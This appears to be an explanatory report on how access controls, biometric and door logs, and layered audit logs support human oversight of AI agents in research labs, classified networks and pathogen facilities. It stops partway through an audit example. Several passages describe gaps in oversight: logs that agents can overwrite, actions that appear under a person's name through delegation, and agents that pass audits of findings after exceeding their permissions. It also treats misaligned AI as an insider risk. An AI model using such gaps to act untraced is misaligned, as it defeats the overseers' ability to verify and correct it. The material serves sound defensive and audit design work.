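# Human oversight of AI agents in secured research facilities: what access controls, logs and supervision reveal

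## What is a secured research facility, and where is the AI agent inside it?

A secured research facility is a research site or computer environment whose operator restricts and records entry, data and network connections. Examples include a government laboratory behind a guarded fence and a company's computer cluster that only certain staff accounts can reach, even if the staff log in from home. Many of these facilities now run AI agents. An AI agent is a language model (a program trained to produce text) that other software runs in a loop so that it can take actions with tools, such as running code or querying a database.

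People who oversee these agents rely partly on the locks, cameras, permissions and logs that the facilities already had. What these can show about an agent depends on where the agent is, and an agent is usually spread over several machines.

### Three settings

In an AI developer's research systems, the agents work on AI itself. *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes a developer that delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems. Its agents write research code and run experiments on the company's own computers. A developer's use of its own models inside the company, including unreleased ones, is usually called internal deployment. Outsiders see little of it, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) suggests research on secure infrastructure that would let outside authorities see more.

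Frontier AI companies already use agents for research on a large scale. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects the companies' self-reported figures. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at any one time in August 2026. OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each human workday in November. The first figure counts agents at one moment and the second measures agent labour relative to human labour, so they don't show which company uses agents more.

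A classified government network carries secret information on computers kept apart from the public internet. The US Department of War grades its computing environments by "impact level". Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) report in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* that AI models now run on the department's classified networks, including environments at Levels 6 and 7. They also report that staff may use agents they have built themselves at Level 5, with the department's most sensitive unclassified data. Their memorandum argues for tighter control of such models, but it draws these claims from the department's own release and trade press.

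The third setting is a biological or chemical laboratory with automated instruments. Researchers call it a self-driving laboratory when software also chooses the experiments. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes the cycle such a laboratory repeats. Software selects the next experiment based on what is known so far and translates it into a protocol that machines can execute. The machines run the experiment, and the software analyses the data, updates its model and selects again. Laboratories have used this cycle for chemical synthesis, catalysts and protein engineering. Language-model agents increasingly connect researchers to the laboratory's software. This avoids much special-purpose programming, but a wrong command to an instrument can break equipment or waste scarce material.

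*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes one such laboratory in Toronto, machine by machine. The agent there decided the order in which samples went through a liquid chromatography–mass spectrometry instrument, which separates a mixture and measures the masses of its molecules. The samples were in 28 wells on one plate. Twenty-four held attempts to make the same dye with different oxidants in different amounts, and four held controls. People prepared the plate, and a researcher then approved the measurement method, the number of injections and the wells the agent could use. Within those limits, the agent did not need approval for each sample.

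### How an agent works, step by step

A language model on its own only emits text. According to *Inference after coding agents* (2026), it becomes an agent when it writes text in a prescribed format that names an action, and a program around the model carries out that action as far as the user's permissions allow. Engineers call this program a harness or a scaffold. A tool call is one request to a tool, with its arguments and the result returned.

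*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) writes the loop as a short algorithm. The harness keeps a list of messages, M. At the start M has two entries, the system prompt (standing instructions) and the user's request. From there:

1. The harness passes the whole of M to the model.
2. The model writes an output, x = LLM(M), and the harness appends x to M.
3. If x contains a tool call, the harness runs the tool and appends the result to M.
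4. The harness goes back to step 1, unless a stopping condition holds.

A run with ten tool calls and a final answer therefore leaves a list of 23 entries. The same loop can drive a robot. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a design in which the model may issue only one tool call per turn, because physical actions and their consequences are hard to predict. In this design, a reply without a tool call ends the task.

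Before a model names an action, it often writes out reasoning, called the chain of thought. In the Toronto case, it might write that a well gave no signal and that the sample transfer may have failed. The transcript is the full text of a session (instructions, messages, tool calls, results and any recorded reasoning). An action log records what the agent did, but not the reasoning that preceded it.

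M is nearly a ready-made transcript in simple systems, but in larger ones the opening instructions come from several sources. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) discusses agents under test, for which the task, the harness and the company that provides the model each contribute part of what the agent reads before it acts. Working out exactly what the agent read can therefore take some effort.

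### Where each step happens

The parts of an AI agent can run on different machines. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) defines an agent as software that connects to a language model, over a network or on the same computer, runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools such as a command line, a file system or a browser. A script of a few dozen lines on a laptop meets that definition, and the model it uses may be running in a data centre in another country. On a classified network, both the agent software and the model must run inside the network's boundary.

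In Toronto, the work passes between the researcher's computer, a laboratory server and a PC that controls the instrument. The table shows the path of one measurement through the system that Liu and colleagues describe; the model's location is based on the usual arrangement for commercial models.

| Step | Where it happens | What it leaves behind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A researcher gives an instruction and approves limits | The researcher's PC, after login | Messages and campaign limits, tied to the owner of the project's shared online room |
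| The model reasons and names a tool | Usually a data centre | The tool call, in the agent service's database; the chain of thought, if the software keeps it |
| Software checks the request | The laboratory server, then the instrument's control PC | An error message for each refusal |
| The instrument measures the sample | The instrument and its control PC | A raw data file and a measurement entry in the experiment database |
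| A background program collects the result and starts the next turn | The laboratory's own software | A copy of the result file and an updated ledger of wells |

The agent made 465 tool calls in the main project room. Automatic checks refused or deferred 12 requests, nine on the laboratory server and three on the control PC. Someone who examined only the instrument's side of the system would miss the first nine, because those requests never left the server.

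Telemetry means records that computers, networks and instruments make automatically, independently of the agent's transcript. The raw files from the Toronto instrument are telemetry. The experiment database that holds them is a less clear case, because the agent service can write to it as well as read it. Each measurement must also be traceable to the command that caused it. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026) proposes timestamped records that link each command to the device states and measurements that followed, though its designers have not yet validated the system on hardware.

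When a tool runs code rather than operating an instrument, the code often runs in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep programs from reaching other systems or the internet. A sandbox is the closest thing an agent has to a locked room, but its isolation depends on software settings that someone has to configure correctly. Network telemetry, if anyone collects it, shows what enters and leaves the sandbox.

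### An actor without a body

A guard, a badge reader and a fingerprint lock all connect an event to a body at a particular place. Much of the paperwork behind them is also written with people in mind. In security programmes, an insider has authorised access and may use it to do harm, knowingly or not. Pistillo and colleagues' memorandum on insider risk found that most, though not all, of the US frameworks it reviewed refer to "a person" or to "personnel". According to *Safe-SDL* (2026), traditional laboratory safety frameworks assume that a human is present at the critical moments, can judge the situation and can step in.

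An agent enters a facility through an account and a network connection. The longest stretch of the Toronto campaign without a message from a researcher lasted 8 hours and 27 minutes, and in that time the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. A door log for those hours could list everyone who entered the building, but it would not show that the agent had submitted any wells.

When an agent connects to a service over a network, the service has to decide whether this agent may take this action for this person at this time. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation (a standards body for online identity), South (2025) divides that decision into two checks. The service has to identify the agent's software, and it has to identify the person and establish what that person delegated. South writes that, in practice, agents often act indistinguishably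 from their users. If a log records only account names, an entry under a chemist's name may mean that she ran the sample or that an agent ran it with her permissions. The Toronto system attributes actions to the owner of the project room, but it also stores the agent's tool calls separately, so a reader has a way to distinguish the agent's actions from the owner's.

Copies make this worse because a single model, unlike a person, can work in many places at once. It can run in thousands of sessions, each with its own list of messages, and some agents start other agents to do parts of a job. "The agent" in a log entry could mean the shared model, one session of it, or an account used by several sessions. Even in the small Toronto campaign, the control PC rejected two requests because another session was using the instrument.

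Computer security has dealt with people working remotely through accounts for decades, so AI agents that work this way are only partly new. South treats an agent as another client program asking a server for access, and considers existing login standards adequate for simple cases inside one organisation, where the agent works while its user is present. The standards are inadequate when agents work for long periods on their own, cross between organisations or serve several people with different permissions. Long periods of independent work and users with different permissions are both common in research facilities.

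### Restricting, recording, monitoring and auditing

"Oversight" can refer to four different activities, and a facility may do one of them well and another hardly at all.

Restricting access means deciding beforehand what an account can reach. The Toronto researchers had a list of approved methods, a cap on injections and a switch that enabled the agent to use the instrument. If these controls work, they keep the agent within set limits, but they don't show which of the permitted actions it took.

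Recording, or writing down what happens, stops nothing by itself. *Right to History* (2026) argues that designers of agent software have concentrated on rules about what agents may do and neglected lasting records that an outsider could verify. The paper promotes its own system for making such records, so its survey of the alternatives may be harsh, but a permission system can run for years without producing evidence that would convince an outsider.

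Monitoring means reading the records during the work, early enough to intervene. The reader may be a person or a program called a monitor, often another AI model, that flags some records for attention. In Toronto, researchers could follow the campaign in the shared room and had an emergency stop. Liu and colleagues say that the stop was never used during the campaign, so their results do not show how well it works.

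Auditing is done after the work, preferably by someone who did not run it. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes auditing from traceability, the system's capacity to reconstruct who started a piece of work and which agent passed what to which. An auditor needs that reconstruction to judge whether each access was authorised when it occurred. An audit of findings checks the results instead, and an agent could pass one after exceeding its permissions. Three organic chemists in Toronto reviewed the agent's identification of the dye, and a separate analysis of the same instrument data supported its ranking of the oxidants, but both checks covered only the chemistry.

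Monitors and auditors depend on what the recording system kept and on when their copy was made. The researchers counted 12 refusals in an exported log, but the control PC refused one more request after the export, so the count does not include it.

### What to ask of a record

The simplest question is which people and agents could act. Permission lists and account settings show this, but they don't show who did act.

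Tool-call logs and telemetry record what an agent did, and the agent's own summary is a poor substitute for them. *Agent-Driven Corpus Linguistics* (2026) describes an agent that searches large collections of text. The software logs every function call with its parameters and result, because a reader could not otherwise tell whether the model had observed a pattern in the texts or made it up.

An auditor will find it harder to establish on whose authority the agent acted. *SARC* (2026), a proposed design for governing agents, would require every log entry to record who requested the action, which agent planned it, which agent executed it, which tool it used, under whose authority and within which constraints. Without these details, a log can look complete and still not show whether a person delegated a decision or an agent took it alone. People can also make authority hard to trace. About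 20 minutes after approving the Toronto campaign, the researcher asked for every well to be measured and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no function for amending an approved campaign, so the change went into the campaign record outside the approval step. The researcher's intent is not in dispute, but an auditor who relied on the approval would have the wrong limit.

A log can list every tool call correctly without showing why the agent made them. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026) therefore calls for audit trails that link each action to the request that triggered it and also record the agent's chain of reasoning.

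## What do biometric locks and cameras show about an agent's actions?

If an auditor finds a tool call that ran at 2 a.m. under a chemist's name, the door log may show whether she was in the building. How far the auditor can trust the log depends on how the lock identifies people and what the facility was required to record.

### How a biometric lock decides

A biometric lock compares a new measurement of someone's body with one taken at enrolment. During enrolment, a security officer checks who the person is, and the person then presses a finger to a scanner or looks into a camera, usually several times. Software picks out the features it will need later, such as the points where fingerprint ridges end or split, and stores them as a template.

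At the door, the lock takes a new sample, extracts the same kinds of features and computes a score, s, for how closely they resemble the template. Two samples from one finger are never identical, since the finger lands at a slightly different angle each time and skin dries out or gets cut. The operator therefore has to pick a threshold, t, and the door opens if s is at least t. This leaves room for two kinds of error:

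- The false-match rate is the probability that s ≥ t when the sample and the template come from different people.
- The false-rejection rate is the probability that s < t when they come from the same person.

Raising t makes false matches rarer and false rejections more common. To reduce both, the operator needs a better sensor or better software.

The false-match rate applies to one comparison, and some locks make many. If the chemist shows a badge first, the software compares her finger only with the template on file for that badge. If she just presses her finger to the scanner, the software has to search everyone's templates. With a false-match rate p and N enrolled people, the chance that a stranger matches at least one of them is

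1 − (1 − p)^N

For p = 1 in 10,000 and N = 500, this is 1 − 0.9999^500 ≈ 0.049, or about 5%. To get the whole search down to 1 in 10,000, the operator would need a false-match rate of about 1 in 5 million per comparison. (The formula treats the comparisons as independent, which is only roughly true, because some people resemble each other more than others do.)

A search can also put the wrong name in the log without letting in a stranger. If an employee's finger scores higher against a colleague's template than against her own, the door correctly opens for an authorised person, but the log records the colleague's name, and probably nobody would notice. For someone trying to work out who instructed an agent, this is worse than a false rejection, which the employee would notice and follow with a second attempt.

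NIST, the US standards agency, publishes guidelines on how people prove their identity when logging in to government systems over a network. The draft of the latest revision tightened the required false-match rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance*. In a search of 500 people, this would cut a stranger's chance of a match from about 39% to about 5%. Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reports that the revision also adds requirements for detecting injected biometric data, meaning data that did not come from the sensor.

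These guidelines don't cover door locks, but they are relevant to agents because people often start an agent after logging in. A fingerprint at login is evidence only of who opened the session, and the commands over the next eight hours could come from that person, someone else or an agent.

### Rooms for intelligence material

The US government keeps some of its most sensitive intelligence in rooms called sensitive compartmented information facilities, or SCIFs. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's Intelligence Community Directive 705, *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities*, sets uniform security requirements for these rooms. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021), version 1.5.1, gives the details.

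It is not entirely clear whether that version still applies. Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore's *Leasing SCIF Space* (2025), a law firm's alert, describes a 2025 overhaul of the directive that added radio shielding and stricter technology for access control and cameras. The Security Industry Association's *Modernizing the Secure Area* (2026) describes a January 2025 memorandum that gave all such rooms in the United States until the end of 2028 to comply with the directive. However, according to Cushman & Wakefield's *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (2026), the Center withdrew its requirement for compliance plans on 4 May 2026, and version 1.5.1 remains in force until a revised one appears. Cushman & Wakefield is a property firm that sells advice about SCIF space, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but its account is the only one of the three that addresses the May decision. The 2021 text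 is therefore probably still the right one to read.

The specifications describe the ideal access control as a cleared person at the entrance who recognises people by sight. Where nobody can watch the door continuously, an automated system must check two of three things: a badge, a PIN of at least four random digits, or a biometric such as a fingerprint or an iris scan. The system's probability of admitting an unauthorised person must be no more than 1 in 10,000, and its probability of refusing an authorised person no more than 1 in 1,000. Manufacturers must certify in writing that their systems meet these limits. In a building where 300 people each come through the door four times a day, the permitted refusal rate would allow about one wrongful refusal a day.

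A SCIF can therefore comply by using badges and PINs instead of biometrics. Its log then shows that someone presented the chemist's badge and entered her PIN, which is good evidence that she was there, provided no one else had both.

The facility must record badges, PINs, levels of access and entries. It must keep records for two years on people it removes from the system. The entry log doesn't necessarily include everyone who went in, because an authorised person may let someone else through after checking that person's authorisation.

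Staff must arm the alarm system when the last person leaves, and the facility must record who armed and disarmed it. An auditor can use these records to identify when the room was believed to be empty. Motion sensors detect people moving around the room during that period, but a computer there can run an agent all night without setting them off.

A camera may watch the entrance to a SCIF and record events for later investigation, but it must not capture classified information when the door opens or let a viewer work out anyone's PIN. An intrusion detection system may include audio or video only with countermeasures and an official's approval. These limits exist because footage of a screen would be another copy of the secrets on it. Footage from a SCIF will therefore usually show people going in and out, but not the screen on which someone reads an agent's output.

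The specifications also require a "technically knowledgeable" escort for anyone who installs or maintains telecommunications equipment without the appropriate clearance. An escort who can't follow the technician's work can confirm only that the technician was there. A person who supervises an AI agent in the room likewise needs to understand what the agent is doing to report more than its presence.

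### Laboratories with dangerous pathogens

US regulations use the term "select agents and toxins" for certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, not AI agents. eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins* (2005), part of the US government's online edition of its regulations, contains the rules for laboratories that hold these materials, with amendments up to August 2026. For each entry into an area that contains them, the laboratory must record the person's name, the name of any escort, and the date and time, and keep the records for three years. The Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* lists the same details, and eCFR includes a parallel rule from the Department of Agriculture.

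The entry rule does not mention exit times. Without them, an auditor can tell who had entered the room by a given moment, but not who was still there. Laboratories can record more. Emory University's *BSL-3 / ABSL-3 Facility Entry / Exit Log* (2017), a form for high-containment laboratories, has columns for time in and time out. The Tarrant County Public Health Department in Texas also asks visitors to its laboratory for the reason for their visit, and it has an additional log for areas with select agents. Neither log has a place to record what the person did inside.

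The regulation covers some of that in a separate inventory record. When someone takes a select agent out of long-term storage, the laboratory has to record when they did it, who they were and what the agent was for. An auditor can then compare the people who entered the room with the people who say they took something from the freezer. If a robot removes the sample on an AI agent's command, it isn't obvious whom to record. Only individuals the government has approved after a security risk assessment by the Attorney General may have access to these materials, and software can't go through that process.

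The rule on sharing credentials has a similar gap. Approved staff must not share their keycards or passwords "with any other person". The entry log is useful in large part because this ban ties each card to one human being. An AI agent using its user's password is not another person, so on a literal reading the rule doesn't cover it.

Escort and camera rules depend on how dangerous the select agent is. Cleaners and repair workers without approval need a continuous escort wherever they might get access to a select agent. Laboratories that hold agents in the most dangerous group, which includes Ebola virus and the anthrax bacterium, must have at least three security barriers and limit access outside business hours to people with specific approval. Laboratories that hold smallpox virus must have four barriers and monitored cameras on its storage area.

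That camera points at the protected object, which a SCIF camera must not do because a picture of a classified document reveals its contents. A picture of a freezer reveals very little, so laboratories can use cameras to check physical work, which intelligence facilities mostly can't do. This should help when a machine does the work.

### Two-person rules and NIST's catalogue of controls

US agencies choose many of their safeguards from another NIST publication, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53). Under its conventional physical controls, an organisation keeps a list of people who may enter, verifies them at the door, escorts visitors where necessary, and keeps and reviews entry logs. Video surveillance is optional.

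An optional control in the part on auditing is more relevant to AI agents. It has the organisation correlate its computer audit records with its physical access records, so an investigator can check whether the person whose account was active was in the building at the time.

The catalogue also includes dual authorisation, or two-person control, under which a command takes effect only after two authorised people approve it. An older, physical version appears in US military rules for nuclear weapons, which require two authorised people to be present, each able to recognise an incorrect act by the other. A door log can show that two people were in a room, but not that either looked at the screen. Dual authorisation in software is more useful for supervising an agent because the approvals are attached to a particular command.

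### What AI developers do

Most public information about OpenAI's physical security comes from the press. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that the company had tightened its controls, including with fingerprint checks. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security to prevent rivals from copying its advanced AI models* relays that report, describing biometric access controls, stricter entry rules at data centres, and internal systems that stay offline unless someone explicitly approves internet access. Employees may work only on projects for which they have specific clearance. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said the changes were part of a broader investment in security and that no specific incident prompted them.

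The background to the report was an accusation that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used OpenAI's models to develop its own, a practice known as distillation. A fingerprint lock can keep unauthorized people out of an office, but it doesn't prevent distillation, which works through the answers a model gives. Keeping systems offline by default matters much more for agents, because it restricts where software can connect regardless of who is in the room. Project clearance could also restrict an agent, if the agent gets no more access than its user has.

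When Anthropic announced stronger security measures in May 2025, it said they included two-party authorisation for access to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. An outsider can't tell from the company's description how often the second party refuses.

Nobody outside the companies reliably knows how they compare. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, estimated that most leading AI developers were finishing the second of five security levels defined by RAND, a research institute, and moving towards the third. A company at the third level should be able to withstand cybercrime groups or insiders, and the fifth is for a company that a nation state has made a priority target. Thiergart helps to lead a task force on reaching the fifth level. Her ratings are a weak guide to where companies stand in 2026, because they are her own estimate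 and predate the report about OpenAI.

Thiergart's argument about why government methods transfer poorly to these companies has probably held up better. She argued that security clearances take too long, strict compartments would slow research, many of the technical staff are not US citizens, and the companies could not persuade their engineers to move to the desert to work beside the data centres. When an engineer works in a different state from the data centre, its entry log may list the technicians who replaced a broken part, but it won't list the engineer who instructed the agent. She also wanted personnel security to cover the models themselves, as a new type of insider threat.

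### Limits from privacy law

Privacy law can limit which biometric records a facility has available for an audit. In Illinois, the Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a private company to give written notice and obtain a written release before it collects someone's fingerprint or face geometry. The company has to destroy the data once the original purpose has ended, or within three years of the person's last interaction with it, whichever comes first. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. A 2024 amendment stopped plaintiffs from counting every scan as a new violation, which had exposed companies to potentially ruinous damages for routinely scanning staff at an entrance.

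The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits using biometric data to identify people unless an exception applies. Explicit consent is one exception, but European regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer, so a company usually needs another legal basis and also has to consider whether a badge would be enough.

A door log that holds only names and times contains no biometric data, and a company can delete a biometric template while keeping the log. The names and times are still personal data under the GDPR, so a company that collected them to control entry can't assume it may later use them to reconstruct what its staff did with AI agents. It should decide on that use in advance and tell people about it.

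### Matching the door log with the agent's log

Suppose the door records show that the chemist left at 18:40 and came back at 08:15, and the tool call ran at 02:10. If the records are right, she didn't type the command at a terminal in the laboratory.

Before AI agents, activity on an account while its holder was away was a fairly good warning sign, because it suggested remote work or a stolen password. With agents, such activity is ordinary. The Toronto agent would have left the same log during its eight hours without a message if every researcher had been at home. An investigator who flagged each mismatch between door records and account activity would flag every overnight run. Giving agents their own accounts would restore much of the warning sign's value, because activity on the chemist's personal account would again suggest that a human was using it.

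The auditor should also check who could have instructed the agent at the time the instruction was given. If the chemist told the agent at 17:30 to work through a plate of samples overnight, her whereabouts at 02:10 hardly matter. The door log shows that she was in the room at 17:30 and could have given the instruction, but so could anyone else in the room or anyone with permission to reach the agent over a network.

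How much the door log narrows the list of people who could have instructed the agent depends on the facility. On a standalone computer inside a SCIF, whoever gave the instruction almost certainly went through the door, although it may have been days before the agent acted if the instruction was in a file. On a company's research cluster that staff use from home, the door log barely narrows the list.

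Camera footage may show who sat at which terminal, or that someone moved a sample by hand at a time when the agent's log has no command to move it. It may also confirm that a laboratory instrument moved when the log has a command for it. But approving an agent's request looks much like answering an email, and a camera across the room can't show which program a computer is running. To find out which program ran, or what a remote session changed, the auditor needs records from the computers.

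Comparing the two kinds of record also depends on their clocks agreeing. If the door system runs four minutes slow, the chemist can appear to have left before a command that she typed herself. An auditor might work out the correct order for one person and one command, but this is harder when an agent made dozens of tool calls in those four minutes.

Door records are more useful for ruling out explanations than for confirming them. The chemist's presence at 17:30 is compatible with almost any account of who instructed the agent. But if staff had armed the alarm and nobody entered before morning, nobody typed the 02:10 command in that room. The auditor can then check the network connections and whatever was already running when the last person left.

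## What must a log contain to show what an agent did?

Suppose an agent queried a restricted database of reaction results at 02:10, when nobody was in the laboratory. An auditor would have to rely on computer records. The query probably left traces in the agent's session, on the server that ran the agent, at the database and on the network between them. Different programs wrote those traces for different purposes, and the agent may have been able to change some of them.

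### Six layers of record

The table describes the usual arrangement. Facilities differ, and the last column depends heavily on how the operator has set up accounts and permissions.

| Record | Who writes it | What it captures | Could the agent write to it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transcript | The harness | Instructions, messages, tool calls, results and any recorded reasoning | Yes, the model writes part of it; it can edit old entries only if its tools reach the file |
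| Tool log | The harness, or a gateway that passes on tool calls | Tool name, arguments, result and time | Its calls create entries; it can edit them only if its tools reach the file |
| Account and permission log | Login services and the systems that grant access | Logins, credentials issued, permissions granted, changed or refused | Normally no, unless it has an administrator's rights |
| Operating-system log | The kernel (the core of the operating system) and monitoring programs attached to it | Programs started, files opened or changed, connections opened | No, if its account lacks administrator's rights |
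| Network log | Firewalls and other equipment between machines | Addresses contacted, times and amounts of data; rarely the content, because most traffic is encrypted | No, if the equipment is outside the agent's reach |
| Instrument log | The instrument's control software | Settings, run times, device errors and raw data | Sometimes: in Toronto, the agent service could write to the database that held the results |

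A model can write "I queried the database and found 40 failed reactions" in the transcript even if no query ran. The harness's entry for the tool call is better evidence, because the harness records it when it runs the call. The database's log is better still, provided the agent doesn't have permission to alter it.

Operating systems have long protected their logs from the programs they run, for example by letting a program add lines to a file but not change old ones. Most agents lack this protection. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* reports that they typically keep a plain log file that other software on the machine can overwrite. The researchers tampered with the log files of three of the four open-source agents they tested.

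The same researchers took their own measurements with small monitoring programs attached to the kernel instead of relying on the agents' logs. These programs recorded events such as file changes as they happened, because an agent might undo a change a minute later and an inspection at the end of the run would miss it. The researchers also had to extend the monitoring to every process and container the agent started, since a tool often runs as a separate program.

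A tool log records only the agent's tool calls. If an agent runs a script that sends hundreds of queries to a database, the tool log may contain only one entry, for running the script. An auditor would find the queries in the database's log, and the operating-system log could show which program opened the connection.

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a research survey, distinguishes logging built into the agent's software from logging at its boundaries, such as a gateway or the kernel. Boundary logging can catch activity that the agent's software doesn't report, but it usually captures little about the task. A kernel entry may show that process 4127 opened a file at 02:10:06 without showing which instruction led to it, or even which of several agents on the machine was responsible.

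An auditor therefore needs a way to match log entries across layers. This is easy if the harness attaches an identifier to each tool call and the database copies that identifier into its own log. Without one, the auditor has to match entries by time and content, which becomes unreliable when several agents send similar queries within the same second.

Mismatches between layers are also informative. If a query appears only in the tool log, the call may have failed before reaching the database. If it appears only in the database log, a script sent it, someone else used the account, or the tool log is incomplete.

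### Why an agent's action appears under a person's name

The database identifies whoever sends a query by a credential, so an agent that uses the chemist's credential leaves her name in the log.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews the common types of credential, which differ in what an auditor can learn from them. An API key is a secret string, and a service that accepts it can't distinguish the intended agent from anyone else who has the string. A token issued under OAuth, the standard behind many "log in with" buttons, can distinguish the person who grants access from the program that uses it. But its permissions are coarse. Permission to "read files" doesn't specify which task the files are for or whether a second agent may read them. A workload identity authenticates the running program but contains no information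 about the person the program works for.

Actions are harder to trace when agents delegate. Suppose the chemist asks agent A to summarise last month's failed reactions. A passes part of the job to agent B with the message "get all records with a yield below 10%". B queries the database with the credential of the server it runs on. The database log then contains the server's account, the query and the time, but nothing about the chemist, her request or agent A.

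Every check succeeded because the server's credential was valid and had permission to read the database. Surapani and colleagues call this an authenticated but unattributed call, and they consider it more dangerous than an unauthenticated one because it looks legitimate. They cite a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, and Strata, an identity-software company. Only 28% of organisations in the survey could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments, a figure they qualify with "if representative".

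An auditor can recover the chain of delegation only if each participant passes on more than the task. One method uses W3C PROV, a standard vocabulary for recording where data came from, which includes the relation "acted on behalf of". The log would record that agent B acted on behalf of agent A and that A acted on behalf of the chemist, so an auditor could follow these links back from the query. But in a large run, dozens of tool calls and thousands of retrieved documents produce a graph that is slow to search.

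Another method, the Human Delegation Provenance protocol, puts the chain of delegation into the credential. The system records the person's authorisation at the start of a session, and each agent that delegates adds a signed entry. Anyone with the issuer's public key and the session identifier can check the chain later, even offline. This works only if every agent adds its entry, which is hard to ensure when the agents come from different suppliers.

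Each delegation should also narrow the permissions. Agent B needed to read some records, so A had no reason to pass on permission to delete them. If the log holds only B's final permissions, an auditor can't tell whether A passed on too much or the chemist granted too much to begin with.

Where a facility checks and records requests affects how much of this it can capture. Software close to the model has access to the task and the conversation, but it can't check tools that run outside it. A check at the database can reliably refuse a query and record the exact table, but it often has only the credential to identify the requester. Surapani and colleagues recommend using several checks together.

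Their review lists the fields an audit log needs. For the 02:10 query, it would hold:

- the task or instruction behind the query
- the permissions in force, including their limits and expiry
- the query itself, with sensitive parts redacted
- the data that came back
- the delegation chain as it stood at that moment
- the result of the permission check, with any approval
- links to the earlier steps that led to the query

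A log must record the permissions an agent had when it acted, because an agent's access can change without anyone changing its code. If a facility approves an agent to read a calendar and someone later connects it to email, today's permission list won't show what the agent could access last month. A facility should also mark an old agent as retired and keep its identity record, so that people reading old logs can still look up the agents named in them.

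Even a complete chain of valid signatures shows only that someone used the chemist's key to delegate authority, not that she foresaw or wanted this particular query. She approved a summary, and two models decided how to produce it. More cryptography won't solve this problem. Surapani and colleagues suggest asking the person again before consequential actions, or proving formally that an action falls within the original instruction.

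### Five conditions for an audit

Agents should be auditable, meaning that authorised people can reconstruct and verify what an agent decided and did, both during a run and afterwards. The developer of the agent software is usually responsible for building the logging, the facility for configuring it and protecting the logs, and the operator of the layer that coordinates several agents for keeping their records consistent with one another.

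Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, turn this into conditions that someone could measure. They start from the verdict an auditor should be able to give, which they write as

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

where s is the action, c the context in which it happened, ν whether it complied with a given rule, r who or what was responsible, and σ the protection that the supporting record has against alteration. Each part of the verdict requires one condition.

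The paper measures action recoverability in two ways. The action coverage rate is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log. Record fidelity is the average share of necessary fields that the log preserves for those actions. A log that recorded only the words "database query" for each of 20 queries would have perfect coverage but almost no fidelity.

The context, c, depends on lifecycle coverage, which is the share of a run's phases that the log captures. These phases include retries, refusals, approvals and handoffs between agents. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that looks up customer records and sends an email, but only after a policy check blocked an earlier email and a person approved a modified version. An auditor who saw only the lookup and the final email couldn't tell this run from an uneventful one.

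A log that records most phases can still omit much of what an agent did. If it captures nine phases out of ten, the missing one might contain a single step or a thousand, so the paper also measures the size of the gap. Reviewers can't always tell from the log alone whether a missing phase went unrecorded or never happened. Markers at the start and end of each phase might help, but Nian and colleagues treat this as an open problem.

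The third condition, policy checkability, is met if a program could decide from the log whether the agent followed a rule. The framework covers only rules about structure, such as "no external network call after access to this type of data unless something has sanitised it". It doesn't cover rules that require judgement about meaning, such as "do not disclose anything that could identify the customer".

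Responsibility attribution requires the whole chain from the action back to the person. An entry that leads from the database to agent B and stops there fails the paper's main measure, though a second measure gives credit for the average length of the chain recovered.

The last condition is evidence integrity, which means the log is protected against undetected changes. The other four depend on it, because even a complete and detailed log is of little use if someone may have rewritten it.

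Nian and colleagues argue that all five are necessary because each can fail while the others hold. They are less sure that five are enough and offer no formal proof. They say that agents with physical effects might need more. In an automated laboratory, for example, a log can accurately record the command to move a sample and the software's reply while the sample is stuck in the gripper.

The paper also leaves each facility to set its own pass marks, including whether recording 95% of actions is enough. That might well be too low for a database of dangerous pathogens.

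### When a log can't decide whether an agent followed a rule

The framework allows three verdicts on whether an agent complied with a rule: comply, violate, or undecidable (⊥). Proposition 1 in the paper gives a condition under which the verdict must be undecidable.

Let π be the rule and L the log. Let F(π) be the set of fields needed to decide the rule, and S(π) the steps in the run whose entries could help to decide it, including any approval steps. S(π) must contain at least one step. For each step s, let R(s, L) be the fields about that step that an auditor can recover from the log. The proposition is then:

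If there is a field f in F(π) such that f ∉ R(s, L) for every s in S(π), then π(L) = ⊥.

If a rule depends on a piece of information that no relevant entry contains, an auditor can't tell from the log whether the agent followed the rule. To decide the rule, the auditor needs every field in F(π) to appear somewhere among the relevant entries, and the missing field f appears in none of them. Nian and colleagues say this isn't a deep result, but it matters in practice because one omission in the design of a log can make a whole class of rules impossible to check, however many events the log holds.

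Suppose agent B queried the restricted database 20 times that night, and its tool log has entries for 18 of the queries. Each entry has the time, the query and the result, and no entry records approval. The action coverage rate is

18 / 20 = 0.9

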